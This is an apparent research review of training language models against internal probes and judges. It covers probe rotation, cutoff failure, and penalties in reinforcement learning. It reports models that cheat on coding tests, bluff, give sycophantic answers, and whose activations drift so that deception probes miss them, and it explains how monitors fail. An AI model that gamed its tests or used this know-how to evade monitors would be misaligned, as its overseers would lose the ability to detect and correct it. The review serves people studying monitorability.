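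Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, found that the activations of some models trained only by reinforcement learning had a cosine of at least 0.9998 with the originals, which was too little change to test whether probes survive it. In Nabi's comparison, the corresponding cosine at the last layer was 0.49. Nabi did not train the public version, so something else in its history may explain part of the gap. It seems safest to assume that drift varies greatly from run to run, and to measure it in a matched run instead of borrowing a figure from another study.

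### Why a large rotation can do little harm

Tsatsos gives a simple prediction for the effect of a rotation. Suppose the good and bad examples form two round clouds of equal size, and the direction between them rotates by an angle θ. The old probe then keeps a share cos θ of the distance between the clouds. If a fresh probe on the new model would have an AUROC of A, the old probe has

Φ(cos θ · Φ⁻¹(A))

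where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. The values below are calculated from this formula and are not experimental results.

| AUROC of a fresh probe | Old probe after a 30° rotation | Old probe after a 63° rotation |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 0.9999 | 0.999 | 0.95 |

Under these assumptions, a rotation of 30° does little harm even to a mediocre probe. A rotation of 63°, which corresponds to Nabi's cosine of 0.45, would ruin a mediocre probe but leave an excellent one quite usable. That cosine therefore does not by itself show that the old direction had stopped working.

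Tsatsos tested real probes on larger changes than most fine-tuning makes. Tsatsos trained the probes to recognise harmful requests in four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each model, one tuned for chat by its developer and one trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model. The direction between safe and unsafe requests had rotated by 17° to 35°, but AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027, and by −0.015 to +0.053 on a separate set of prompts. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC, and for the reasoning models the probes kept more of the separation between safe and unsafe requests than the cosine of the rotation angle predicts. Some of the rotation may have been in directions that the probes don't use.

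This result agrees with Duan's on XSTest, a collection of unsafe requests and safe ones that use the same alarming words. Tsatsos fitted the probes on XSTest, and Duan used it for the refusal probe, which rarely degraded. Both studies therefore suggest that probes for this distinction are robust. They appear to contradict each other because Duan's probes for three other tasks degraded more often, so the robustness may not extend to every probe.

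### When the ranking survives but the cutoff fails

A probe can also fail in use while its AUROC stays stable. On the base models, Tsatsos's probes at their default cutoff flagged 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous. On the reasoning models, the same probes with the same cutoff flagged 38% to 68%. Their AUROC on these prompts fell only slightly in two of the four models and rose in the other two.

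Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) give a more dramatic example in *Honesty Is a Race*. They asked a model whether a conclusion followed from a set of facts and rules. The model received some reward for answering "derivable" even without a valid proof, but was rewarded for "underivable" only if it backed up the answer correctly. When the reward for "underivable" was too small, the model learned to call almost everything derivable. Before this training, they had fitted a probe that distinguished the two kinds of problem, and they did not use it in the reward.

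In the ten models that collapsed into bluffing, the probe's AUROC was still between 0.92 and 0.99, but at its original cutoff it classed between 55% and 98% of the underivable problems as derivable. In runs that ended honestly, including some that had bluffed for a while and recovered, the probe was 91% to 99.6% accurate at the same cutoff.

The honest runs used the same task and algorithm, so they show that reinforcement learning does not always make the cutoff unreliable. In the runs where the model learned to give the false answer, the scores moved towards that answer. Bottman and Oblomkov conclude that the model still represents the truth, which the high AUROC supports. But the score may also depend partly on what the model is about to say, in which case no single cutoff would work for both an honest model and a bluffing one. Choosing a new cutoff would require labelled examples from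 the trained model.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports the same pattern in training that did penalise a frozen probe's score: harmful responses came to score below the fixed cutoff but remained separable from benign ones. A developer therefore cannot infer from this pattern alone that feedback caused it.

### Training that changes what a model regards as deceptive

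Wong and colleagues trained a model with a penalty from a deception probe and found an average drift of −0.24. They concluded that an ordinary penalty in the reward is enough to teach a model to evade the probe by shifting its representations. A researcher from another study of training against probes replied with a different explanation. In this account, reinforcement learning first leads the model to cheat on its coding tests. The model then trains on many of its own cheating responses and comes to represent that kind of cheating as acceptable. The deception probe gives these responses lower scores because the model no longer represents them as deceptive.

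The researcher checked this with a quiz about whether it is all right to override the tests, where a higher score meant more approval. The original model scored 6 out of 20. The researcher also measured how the probe's score changed on cheating transcripts.

| Further training | Change in probe score | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning without a probe | −0.17 | 10 |
| Reinforcement learning with a probe penalty | −0.25 | 14 |
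| Fine-tuning on responses from the penalised models | −0.27 | 12 |
| Fine-tuning on covert cheats that the original model wrote when asked | −0.13 | 10 |

Comparing the first two rows shows that about two thirds of the drift occurred without the probe in the reward, so the penalty might explain the remaining −0.08. Even that is uncertain, because Wong and colleagues' 95% confidence interval for the drift under their penalty (−0.37 to −0.12) includes the −0.17 measured without one, although the two figures may not come from the same texts.

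Fine-tuning on the penalised models' responses produced the whole shift, with no probe involved at that stage, so the penalty need not have acted on the activations directly. This fits the earlier argument that a penalty in the reward puts no direct pressure on the encoding. The penalty could still be partly responsible, because it had helped to select those responses. The researcher noted that cheating in the penalised runs was more covert, and training on more covert cheating may change a model more. The last row of the table avoids this problem, since neither reinforcement learning nor a probe had shaped those cheats, and it still shows about half of the effect.

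The reply also notes that the drift was largest at layer 22, the layer that the probe read. This could mean that the model had learned to evade that particular probe, or that what the model represents as deceptive had really changed. The developers chose layer 22 because the probe worked best there, so a real change should also be most visible at that layer. Layer 27, which no probe monitored, shifted a lot too, and by similar amounts in the runs without a penalty and in the fine-tuned models.

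These experiments cannot show that a changed belief caused the drift. Training on cheating could separately lower the probe's score and raise the quiz score, and a model might approve of cheating in its quiz answers only because it has learned to produce text that goes with cheating. A stronger test would change the model's opinion without showing it any cheating, then check the probe. The quiz is also short. If its answers are independent, the difference between 10 and 14 has a standard error of about 3, so it could easily be chance.

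If the explanation is right, whether the probe has failed depends on what the developer wanted it to measure. It may still accurately measure what the model regards as deceptive, because m is now lower for the same text, but it has become worse at detecting cheating, because overriding the tests is still cheating regardless of how the model regards it. An affine map fitted on such transcripts would treat the change of belief as drift and tend to reverse it. That would help a developer who wants to catch cheating but mislead one who wants to know whether the model still sees anything wrong with it.

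## What experiments show when scores become losses, rewards or labels

A probe's score can fall because the model writes different text or because it encodes the same text differently. How strongly training encourages each change depends on whether the score is used in the loss, the reward or a set of labels, and the gradient of the training objective shows the difference exactly. Experiments on small models mostly agree with this account, but in the largest experiment the same text also came to score lower during reinforcement learning, where no gradient passes through the probe.

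### The gradient term that standard training omits

Suppose a developer subtracts λ times the score from the reward. Leaving out the prompt and the KL penalty to keep the formulas short, the developer wants to maximise

J = sum over all responses y of π(y)·[r(y) − λ·s(y)]

where π(y) is the probability that the model writes y, r(y) is the task reward and s(y) is the probe's score. If the probe reads the model in training, a change in the model's weights affects both π and s. Write ∇ for the gradient with respect to those weights. The product rule gives

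∇J = sum of ∇π(y)·[r(y) − λ·s(y)] − λ · sum of π(y)·∇s(y)

Because ∇π(y) equals π(y)·∇log π(y), both sums are averages over the model's own responses:

∇J = average of [r(y) − λ·s(y)]·∇log π(y) − λ · average of ∇s(y)

The first average is the policy gradient, which makes well-rewarded responses more likely. The second lowers responses' scores without changing the responses. The two averages match the selection and transmission terms of the Price equation.

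Standard reinforcement learning computes only the policy gradient, because the software treats the reward as a number that does not depend on the weights. This usually makes no difference. A unit test, for example, gives the same result for the same program whatever the model's weights are, so the second average is zero. For a probe that reads the current model, it is not zero. Baxter and Bartlett (2001), in *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, add this missing term to their algorithm when rewards depend directly on the parameters, and credit earlier work on such rewards. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, write out both terms for probes.

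An invented example shows how much the omitted term can matter. A model cheats with probability 0.5, and cheating earns 0.5 more than honest work. The probe gives cheating text a score of 1 and honest text a score of 0, and λ is 1. Relative to honest work, cheating is therefore worth 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the policy gradient makes it steadily less common. The omitted term would make training adjust the score of the cheating text as well. If p, the probability of cheating, is a logistic function of one weight, the gradient on that weight is 0.5 × 0.5 × (−0.5) = −0.125, while the gradient on the score is −0.5, four times as large. After two steps of size 1, the cheating text scores only 0.03. Cheating is then worth 0.47 more than honest work, so training makes it more common from the third step onwards.

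Real models are more complicated than this example, because the same weights determine both the words and the activations, and no single weight sets the score. But the example shows why *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* separates using a probe in the loss from using it in the reward, and describes the loss as giving "strong gradient signals on how to break it".

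| Where the score enters | Changes which text the model writes | Pushes directly on the encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Loss, on a fixed set of texts | Only as a side effect | Yes |
| Loss, on the model's own responses | Yes, if training keeps the policy gradient too | Yes |
| Reward | Yes | No |
| Preference labels | Yes | No |
| Screening | Yes | No |

### Why the encoding can still move

Some researchers object that moving a probe from the loss to the reward only slows the damage. They argue that reinforcement learning is designed to optimise quantities that have no usable gradient, so if a model can misbehave and still score low on the probe, it will learn to do so with enough training. They are right about the text a model produces, because selection favours any response that the probe underrates, whether or not the update includes the gradient through the probe.

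The effect of selection on the encoding is less clear. After a small update of size η in the direction g, the score of a fixed text y changes by about η·∇s(y)·g. If g includes the omitted term, that term contributes −η·λ·|average of ∇s|² to the average change. This can't be positive, so the term pushes down the scores of existing text at every step. The policy gradient also contributes, because changing the weights to make some responses more likely will usually change the probe's reading too, but its contribution can have either sign. A score in the reward can therefore cause drift, but the derivation doesn't show that the drift must be downward. This drift doesn't occur if the probe reads a frozen copy, as in the training by Prasad and colleagues.

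Fel and colleagues likewise point out that removing the gradient does not freeze the probe's input, because the activations still change with each update. In their experiments, the original probe remained largely reliable when no gradient flowed through its score. When they let the gradient through in reinforcement learning, the original probe became substantially worse, even in runs where training suppressed cheating. This is what we would expect from the derivation. The work comes from Goodfire, which develops this kind of training method and so has a stake in the results.

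### Toxic comments in the loss and in preference labels

Wehner and Fritz compared the loss with preference labels on the same task. For the loss, they fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B on 10,000 toxic online comments while penalising the probe's score on that text. Because the comments were fixed, the model could not lower the probe's score by writing milder text. The penalty acted only through the term that reinforcement learning omits, averaged over the comments instead of the model's own responses.

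They then measured how often the model gave toxic replies to 100 toxic comments. Before training, 22% to 23% of replies were toxic. They also tested three sets of probes: those used in training, two held-out probes fitted on separate data, and two probes refitted to the trained model.

| Training | Toxic replies | AUROC, training probes | AUROC, held-out probes | AUROC, refitted probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
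| Fine-tuning, no probe | 38% | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| One probe in the loss | 35% | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Ten probes in the loss | 35% | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |
| Labels from a text classifier | 11% | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| Labels from one probe | 14% | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Labels from ten probes | 15% | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

With one probe in the loss, that probe ended 0.032 below its level in ordinary fine-tuning, while refitted probes did slightly better than before. This is what we would expect when the loss acts directly on one direction in activation space. Behaviour improved by only three replies in a hundred, which could easily be chance. A stronger penalty did not clearly help. Wehner and Fritz tried weights from 1 to 1,000 with three ways of combining ten probes, and toxicity stayed between 32% and 42%, compared with 40% without a penalty. Perhaps training mostly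 changed how the model encoded the comments, not how it replied, but the paper does not report AUROC for those runs.

Training on preference labels from a probe left that probe with an AUROC of 0.977. Surprisingly, training on labels from a text classifier, with no probe involved, degraded the probes far more. Wehner and Fritz suggest that, to learn a preference, a model has to keep the features that separate preferred from rejected responses.

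That may be true, but their experiment puts little optimization pressure on the probe. They computed the labels once, from the original model's activations, before training began, so changes in the model during training could not affect the scores. Each label also came from a choice among five responses. If scores are normally distributed, the lowest of five is on average about 1.16 standard deviations below the mean, so this procedure seldom reaches the rare responses that a probe misjudges badly.

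Some of the fall to 0.770 with classifier labels could also be due to the classifier becoming less accurate. The researchers used the same classifier to label replies for fitting the probes and to measure toxicity. If it also supplied the labels for the AUROC tests, even a perfect probe would have appeared to get worse, because training against the classifier would have favoured toxic replies that it misclassified as harmless.

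All of these figures come from one seed and a model with a billion parameters, and Wehner and Fritz describe them as noisy. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* uses a more demanding set-up, because it scores new responses from the current model at every step, with probes that are either frozen or updated during training.

### Penalties in reinforcement learning

Wong and colleagues also fed their probe's scores back into training throughout the run. The probe scored new responses from Qwen3-4B at each of 400 steps, and they repeated every intervention with ten seeds. They counted a run as a failure if cheating responses outnumbered correct ones, or if the model's share of correct answers fell below half its starting value.

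With no monitor, all ten runs on the coding task ended in cheating. With a penalty of 3.0 for each flag from the deception probe, most runs still ended in cheating, and the trained models solved slightly fewer problems than the original model.

The model first adopted kinds of cheating that the probe would have underrated even on the original model's activations. The probe's scores for the same text fell only later, after cheating had become the main behaviour. The probe therefore failed at first because training selected responses that it underrated, which required no change in how the model encoded text.

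They measured the later change as representation drift, on a score that runs from 0 to 1:

| Probe and intervention | Average drift | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Deception probe, penalty | −0.24 | −0.37 to −0.12 |
| Probe fitted to this task's cheats, same three seeds | 0.00 | −0.01 to 0.01 |
| Probe fitted to this task's cheats, seven new seeds | −0.32 | −0.36 to −0.27 |
| Runs that collapsed against a probe | −0.62 | −0.80 to −0.45 |

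Wong and colleagues trained the second probe on responses from three unmonitored runs. It suppressed cheating both when they repeated those runs and when they used seven new seeds, but with the new seeds it drifted more than the deception probe had. The seed mainly changes the order of the training problems, so it is hard to see why it should matter so much, and one side of the comparison has only three runs.

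These runs fit poorly with the explanation that drift occurs because the model stops representing cheating as deceptive. If that change requires the model to cheat repeatedly first, there should be little drift in runs where cheating never becomes established.

In another run, Wong and colleagues lowered the deception probe's threshold so that it flagged about 60% of responses at the start. They saw no cheating in this run, so every flag was a false alarm. By the end, the probe flagged almost nothing, and its average drift was −0.2. This made the probe more accurate on the run's own responses, but its recall on a separate set of cheating responses fell from 89% to 48%. A developer watching only the model's behaviour would have considered the run a complete success and missed this drop. However, this is a single run, and without a matched run that left out the probe, we can't tell how much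 of the drift would have happened anyway.

In their own measurements across layers, scores fell at layer 22, which the probe read, and somewhat at layer 18. They did not fall at layer 9, and they rose slightly at layers 27 and 35. The change looks more local than in the follow-up experiments in which layer 27 also shifted a lot, and it fits an effect of the penalty better than a general change of opinion. The two sets of measurements used different texts, so the difference between them may not be real.

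Wong and colleagues also seem to disagree with Fel and colleagues about whether a probe still works once it is part of the reward. Both could be right, because an average fall of 0.24 in the scores can make a fixed threshold useless but leave the ranking intact, as in the earlier example where every score fell by the same amount. The two studies also used different probes and tasks, so settling the question would require running both probes on both tasks and reporting drift, AUROC and recall for each.

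### How strong the penalty should be

A weak penalty doesn't stop cheating, and a strong one gives the model more reason to please the probe than to do the task. To measure this balance, Wong and colleagues define monitor reward dominance as the average over the first 20 steps of

|penalty from the monitor| / (|reward for compiling| + |reward for passing the tests|)

Suppose the monitor flags 10% of responses and each flag carries a penalty of 3.0. The average penalty is then 0.3. If nearly all the code compiles and 20% of it passes the tests, the other rewards average 0.5 + 0.2 × 3.0 = 1.1, so dominance is 0.3 / 1.1, or about 0.27.

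The experiments varied dominance by halving or doubling the penalty, moving the threshold, and switching between a fixed penalty and one proportional to the score. Higher dominance was associated with fewer failed runs (a correlation of −0.65) and more negative drift (−0.24). The second correlation is weak, accounting for only about 6% of the variation in drift between runs.

Light penalties did not reduce cheating; the model kept cheating and was occasionally penalized. With a heavy penalty, proportional to the score and given double weight, 40% of runs collapsed. In these runs, the average penalty was nearly as large as the reward for a correct answer, and the model ended up giving useless responses with low scores. A proportional penalty applies to almost every response, including honest ones, so the model can always reduce it by finding a response with a lower score.

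Screening completely avoided drift when used with probes, because it never gives a response a lower reward for a higher score. But the model still learned to cheat in ways that the probe had scored too low from the start.

Even when Wong and colleagues used the true labels to remove every cheating response, four of ten runs still ended in cheating. Their definition of cheating did not cover failed attempts to cheat, or responses that tampered with the tests but also solved the problem. Those responses stayed in training, and as they became common, so did the cheating that the screen removed. A penalty for cheating would have pushed the model away from the responses the definition missed as well, because penalising a response tends to make similar ones less likely.

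They advise combining screening with a low threshold, which discards many borderline responses along with the clear cases, and including easier problems so that honest work is rewarded more often. They tested this on a second task, in which a model answers patients' questions and gets partial credit for agreeing with a wrong diagnosis. The probe was poor, with an AUROC of 0.65, and at the threshold they chose it caught 75% of sycophantic answers and falsely flagged 48% of the others. Still, sycophancy fell by 22.4 percentage points relative to unmonitored training, to the level of a model trained without the loophole, while performance dropped by 1.2 points. Without these changes, a penalty based on the same probe had not reduced sycophancy.

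On a third task, writing short biographies, the best probe intervention reduced fabrication by only 9 points. The probe caught 68% of fabrications in testing but only about 30% of those that emerged during training. Screening and easier problems made the results slightly worse on this task, so the advice may not apply to every task.

### Random errors against systematic errors

Under feedback, lasting damage comes from persistent probe errors, which give the same kind of response an undeservedly good score every time. Wong and colleagues came closest to testing this when they built monitors with purely random errors, flipping a random share of the true labels to give an accuracy of 90%, 70% or 50%. Such a monitor never consistently overrates one kind of response, so the model has no pattern in the errors to learn.

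The 90% monitor catches 90% of cheating responses and falsely flags 10% of honest ones. With the coding task's usual rewards and penalty, and honest attempts succeeding about 35% of the time, the expected rewards are

cheating: 0.5 + 3.0 − 0.9 × 3.0 = 0.8

trying: 0.5 + 0.35 × 3.0 − 0.1 × 3.0 = 1.25

so trying pays better. (If the monitor falsely flagged only correct attempts, the second figure would be about 1.45.)

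The same rewards give a simple rule, which Wong and colleagues do not state. With a monitor of accuracy a and a solve rate of q, trying pays better when

a > 1 − q/2

At a solve rate of 35%, the monitor must be more than 82.5% accurate. At 20%, the original model's average on these problems, it must be more than 90% accurate. If easier problems raise the solve rate to 49%, about 76% is enough. This is probably part of why easier problems reduced cheating in the monitored runs, although they also reduced it in runs without a monitor.

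An average across problems can mislead because GRPO compares responses to the same problem. With the 90% monitor, cheating still earns more reward than trying on any problem the model solves less than 20% of the time. On a problem it never solves, trying earns 0.2 and cheating earns 0.8.

Monitors with equal accuracy can differ in recall, so comparing the random monitors with the real ones takes some care. The table uses the same calculation for each monitor, based on the published recall and false-positive rates.

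| Monitor | Recall | False positives | Reward for cheating | Reward for trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random errors, 90% accurate | 90% | 10% | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| Random errors, 70% accurate | 70% | 30% | 1.40 | 0.65 |
| Deception probe, 76% accurate | 51% | 9.6% | 1.97 | 1.26 |
| Language-model judge, 86% accurate | 67% | 3.5% | 1.48 | 1.45 |

Before training, the 70% monitor leaves cheating with an advantage of 0.75, slightly more than the probe's 0.71 and far more than the judge's roughly 0.03. It still matched or beat both at suppressing cheating and improving performance, though it should have done worst if only these rates mattered. The real monitors had performed poorly, but the comparison still suggests that systematic errors do more harm than their number implies.

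A larger penalty can also make up for a monitor's random errors, unless the monitor is only 50% accurate, which is guessing. With the 70% monitor and a solve rate of 35%, any penalty above about 4.9 makes honest trying earn more than cheating. A larger penalty doesn't help if the monitor always misses one kind of cheating, because that kind still earns 3.5, while trying never earns more than 1.55 on average.

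This is good evidence for the input-noise account, but not a clean test of it. The random monitors used true labels instead of activations, so their accuracy could not drift. A better experiment would flip the same share of labels at random in one condition and according to some feature of the response in the other, with recall and false positives matched.

### Judges that fail together

The judge is a separate language model, Qwen3 235B, that reads only the text, so the trained model's encoding cannot affect its scores. Any decline in its accuracy must come from a change in what the trained model writes. In the first three runs with this judge as the monitor, its accuracy fell by 43%, so selection can evidently make a monitor much less accurate without any drift.

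Wong and colleagues then gave the same responses to three judges that had played no part in the training:

| Judge | Change in accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 235B, used in training | −43% | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −34% | −50% to −19% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −33% | −51% to −14% |
| GLM 5.1 | −30% | −48% to −12% |

The held-out judges lost at least 70% as much accuracy as the judge used in training. They must have shared many of its errors, perhaps because the judges were trained on similar text or all used the same prompt, so keeping a judge out of training did not make it an independent check.

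Using a stronger judge during training did help. Models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of problems, compared with 12.7% for those trained against Qwen3 235B, even though the judges had performed similarly in earlier tests. Tests on existing responses could not have revealed this difference, because it depends on how a judge handles responses that have not been written yet.

### Three seeds and ten

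In December 2025, Wong and colleagues had published a much more favourable result from an earlier version of the coding task. They trained the same model for 200 steps with three seeds, and penalised it using a linear probe with an AUROC of 0.99. None of the three runs ended in cheating, and none produced more than three cheating responses. Although the probe was only about 80% accurate during training, it did better than a 90% accurate monitor whose errors were random, which failed in one of three runs.

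The ten-seed experiments reversed that order, with random errors outperforming the real probe. These experiments trained for twice as long and used a deception probe built from other data, whereas the earlier probe had learned from examples of cheating on the same task. They also included a probe fitted to the task's own cheats, which again suppressed cheating. So the favourable result seems to hold for a developer who already has examples of the misbehaviour, though the drift of −0.32 on new seeds shows a possible downside.

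Three runs are also very few. An intervention that fails 30% of the time would produce three clean runs 34% of the time, but ten only 3% of the time. The difference between no failures and one failure in three is therefore no evidence that the probe was better than random errors.

### A probe that chose well and trained badly

A small student project at Stanford distinguishes a probe's accuracy from its value as a reward. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter model on arithmetic puzzles and fitted a probe that scored correct solutions higher than incorrect ones, with an AUROC of 0.98. When they sampled 16 answers and kept the highest-scoring one, accuracy rose from 54.9% to 67.0%.

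They then used the same probe as the only reward. Little seemed to go wrong for about 30 steps, but by step 99 the average probe score had risen from 0.45 to 0.99 while the share of correct answers had fallen from 57% to 32%. In a second run, which started from an earlier version of the model, the share of correct answers fell by 22 percentage points. Choosing among 16 answers applies the probe's errors once, to text the model would have written anyway, whereas training applies them at every step, to text already shaped by earlier steps.

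Two milder designs avoided the collapse. In one, Yeung and Ramaswamy multiplied the score by the result of an exact check, so the reward for a wrong answer was at most 0.1. In the other, the exact check supplied the reward, and the probe was used only to select which four of eight rollouts to learn from. Neither design improved accuracy statistically significantly over training on the exact check alone. Both also require an exact check, which developers usually lack where they would most want a probe.

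## Refitting the probe while the model trains

A heater's b changes as the heater weakens with age, so an engineer who relies on an old estimate will eventually control the room's temperature badly. The engineer can fix this by re-estimating b from time to time, but each new estimate needs variation from outside the feedback. Similarly, a developer can refit the probe to the model's current activations during training. A fixed set of labelled texts supplies the outside variation, because nothing the model learns can change the labels.

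*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability*, a September 2026 study from ETH Zurich and Tübingen, compared refitted probes with frozen ones. Harmful behaviour fell steeply with refitted probes and much less with frozen ones. Probes fitted from scratch afterwards could still detect the property, at least in the texts used to test them.

### One step of training

For harmfulness, the researchers used two models that comply with harmful requests. One was Llama 3 8B Instruct after abliteration, a procedure that removes the direction in activation space behind refusals. The other was Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1, which has no moderation mechanism. A training step with one linear probe has four parts:

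1. The current model answers 8 harmful and 8 harmless prompts, in up to 256 tokens each. Researchers call such responses on-policy, because they come from the model in training.
2. The probe scores every token of the responses, using activations from layer 19.
3. The optimiser holds the probe fixed and updates the model (through LoRA matrices) to reduce a probe loss plus a KL term.
4. The probe trains for another 2,000 small steps on 750 harmful and 750 harmless labelled responses, using the updated model's activations.

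The three regimes differ only in the last part, refitting the probe. A frozen probe is not refitted, a continuously updated probe is refitted starting from its previous weights, and a retrained probe is refitted from scratch. Some runs replaced the single linear probe with 16 non-linear ones and counted a token as flagged if any of them flagged it.

The probe loss averages the charge introduced earlier, max(0, 1 + s), over all tokens. Researchers call this a hinge loss.

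The KL term compares the model with its original version on 16 ordinary exchanges per step, drawn from a pool of 1,000. It discourages changes in how the model handles everyday requests, but changes in the model's answers to harmful prompts don't directly raise the KL term.

This training uses only the gradient through the probe, which standard reinforcement learning leaves out, and has no policy gradient. The text changes only because the weights that produce the activations also produce the next words. One would therefore expect the model to represent its responses differently in its activations but keep writing them, and with frozen probes it largely did.

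### Harmfulness, honesty and utility

The researchers measured harmfulness with StrongREJECT, a judge's rating from 0 to 1 of how far a response helps with a harmful request. These are the averages over 40 held-out requests:

| Regime | Mistral, 1 linear probe | Mistral, 16 non-linear probes | Llama, 1 linear probe | Llama, 16 non-linear probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
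| Frozen | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Continuously updated | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.05 |
| Retrained | 0.09 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.22 |

For comparison, the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct, with its refusals intact, scored 0.09. Preference training (DPO) on 750 pairs lowered Mistral's score to 0.15 but the abliterated Llama's only to 0.52.

The gap between frozen and refitted probes is large and appears in all four columns. The differences between the two refitted regimes are less reliable. When the researchers rescored the same checkpoints on the same 40 requests for another experiment, Llama's figure rose from 0.22 to 0.35 with one continuously updated probe and from 0.22 to 0.38 with 16 retrained probes.

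The researchers chose each checkpoint by taking those that kept at least 95% of the model's original utility and picking the least harmful on a separate set of requests. Utility was the average score on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and instruction following. With continuously updated probes, instruction following fell by 1 to 7 percentage points, while the change in mathematics ranged from a 2-point drop to a 6-point gain. Each of these two tests had only 100 questions, so changes of this size could easily be due to chance.

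In the honesty experiment, the researchers trained Qwen3-14B, a reasoning model, for 30 steps against probes at layers 20 to 35. They tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that checks whether a model under pressure contradicts what it says when asked plainly. The share of honest answers rose from 47% to 63% with one linear probe per layer, 70% with 16 non-linear probes and 75% with 16 linear ones. These gains are probably somewhat inflated, because the researchers picked the best checkpoint using the same 100 prompts. They report honesty results only for continuously updated probes, so it's unclear whether refitting was necessary for these gains.

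The new behaviour was easy to undo. After further fine-tuning on 400 harmless conversations, the harmfulness of the Llama model trained with 16 continuously updated probes rose from 0.09 to 0.83. With the same conversations, the harmfulness of the ordinary Llama 3 8B Instruct rose only from 0.11 to 0.12. The study suggests, without testing it, that further training may override the small LoRA update that had made the abliterated model safe.

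### Why the frozen probe failed

When the probe was frozen, the probe loss fell to zero while the model kept giving harmful answers. The scores of harmful and harmless responses fell together until the average harmful response was on the harmless side of the probe's boundary. The two groups stayed separable, as in the earlier example where all scores fell by the same amount.

Refitting the probe corrects for such a fall. Suppose texts labelled harmful score 2, texts labelled harmless score −2, and the model's own harmful responses also score 2. Training then lowers every score by 3.

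| | Before the shift | After the shift, frozen probe | After the shift, refitted probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled harmful texts | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Labelled harmless texts | −2 | −5 | −2 |
| Model's own harmful responses | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Loss on those responses | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The frozen probe's loss is zero, so further training cannot lower it. The labelled texts have all moved by 3, so refitting the probe on them adds 3 to b, and the model's responses score as harmful as before. If the model had written harmless responses instead, they would score −2 both before and after the refit. Refitting therefore removes the benefit of any shift that the labelled texts share, which leaves better behaviour as one of the few lasting ways to lower the loss.

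The refitted probes also turned by up to about 90° from their original direction. Under Tsatsos's formula, a probe at right angles to the current direction does no better than guessing if the harmful and harmless examples form round clouds. The probes probably turned because each update reduces the separation along the probe's current direction, so the next fit relies more on other directions. Some of the turn may be unrelated to changes in the model, since many different directions can separate 1,500 examples in a space of thousands of dimensions. Fitting two probes to the same unchanged model and measuring the angle between them would give a baseline.

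### Harmless without refusing

Models trained with continuously updated probes explicitly refused in at most 1% of responses at the selected checkpoints. When asked for a tutorial on making a bomb, the trained Llama explained that a "bomb" in cooking is an exceptionally tasty dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. Other responses looked like harmful answers but lacked usable content, and many, particularly from Mistral, were broken or repetitive text.

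The probe loss penalises tokens that resemble harmful responses and doesn't specify what a good response looks like, so a clear refusal, a fajita recipe and gibberish can all reach a loss of zero. The developer may have wanted a model that recognises a dangerous request and declines it, but the labels mark whether a response is harmful. By that narrower definition, m did fall. But the broken text means that part of the improvement came from the model losing its ability to answer such prompts.

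*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* suggests why reinterpretation was so common. In its experiments, pushing activations along a harmfulness direction can make a model treat harmless instructions as harmful, while pushing them along a separate refusal direction tends to produce refusals without changing that judgement. Training against a harmfulness probe pushes activations towards the harmless side, so it may lead the model to read a dangerous request as an innocent one. The September study did not test this explanation, but it fits the fajitas example well.

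If it's right, the training could make the model less careful with dangerous requests by making it worse at recognising them. There is also no reason to expect a harmfulness probe to penalise a response that only pretends to comply. Under the study's instructions for classifying responses, this kind counts as "deceptive", so training against harmfulness may have increased deception, which nobody was scoring.

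The honesty runs had fewer of these problems. Responses stayed coherent, and the model typically challenged a false premise or admitted something the original model had concealed.

### What fixed labels can correct

Like the thermostat's dial, a fixed label isn't affected by the feedback. Training the model may change how the probe scores a labelled text, but the text and its label stay the same. The developer therefore knows m for these texts throughout training and can measure the probe's error on them at every step.

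Write e_ref for the average probe error on the labelled texts and e_own for the average error on the model's own responses. Subtracting the measured error from the average score of the model's responses gives

average s − e_ref = average m + (e_own − e_ref)

Refitting makes roughly this correction automatically, along with a correction for rotation. It works if both kinds of text have the same average error, as in the example where everything moved by 3. Otherwise the difference remains, and training pushes down the sum of misbehaviour and that difference. (This formula is derived here; the study doesn't use it.)

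An instrument must also move the input, and the corresponding requirement here is that the labelled texts resemble the misbehaviour the developer wants to detect. People wrote or collected those texts before training, and the model may later misbehave in a way that none of them contains. The activations may also differ because the model is reading supplied text when it processes a labelled response, and it may represent harm there differently from harm in an answer it is writing itself. Affine realignment would have the same weakness if fitted on supplied text.

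The labels contain errors. The harmfulness labels come from *BeaverTails* (2023), a dataset in which crowdworkers judged whether an answer was safe in the context of its question. Pairs of workers agreed on 81.68% of the safety labels. If all workers make independent mistakes at the same rate, each is wrong about 10% of the time, since 1 − 2 × 0.102 × 0.898 is about 0.817. A perfect detector tested against one worker's labels would then have an AUROC of about 0.90. Combining several workers' labels would raise that ceiling, but the study's figures of 0.84 to 0.90 may depend as much on the quality of the labels as on the quality of the probes.

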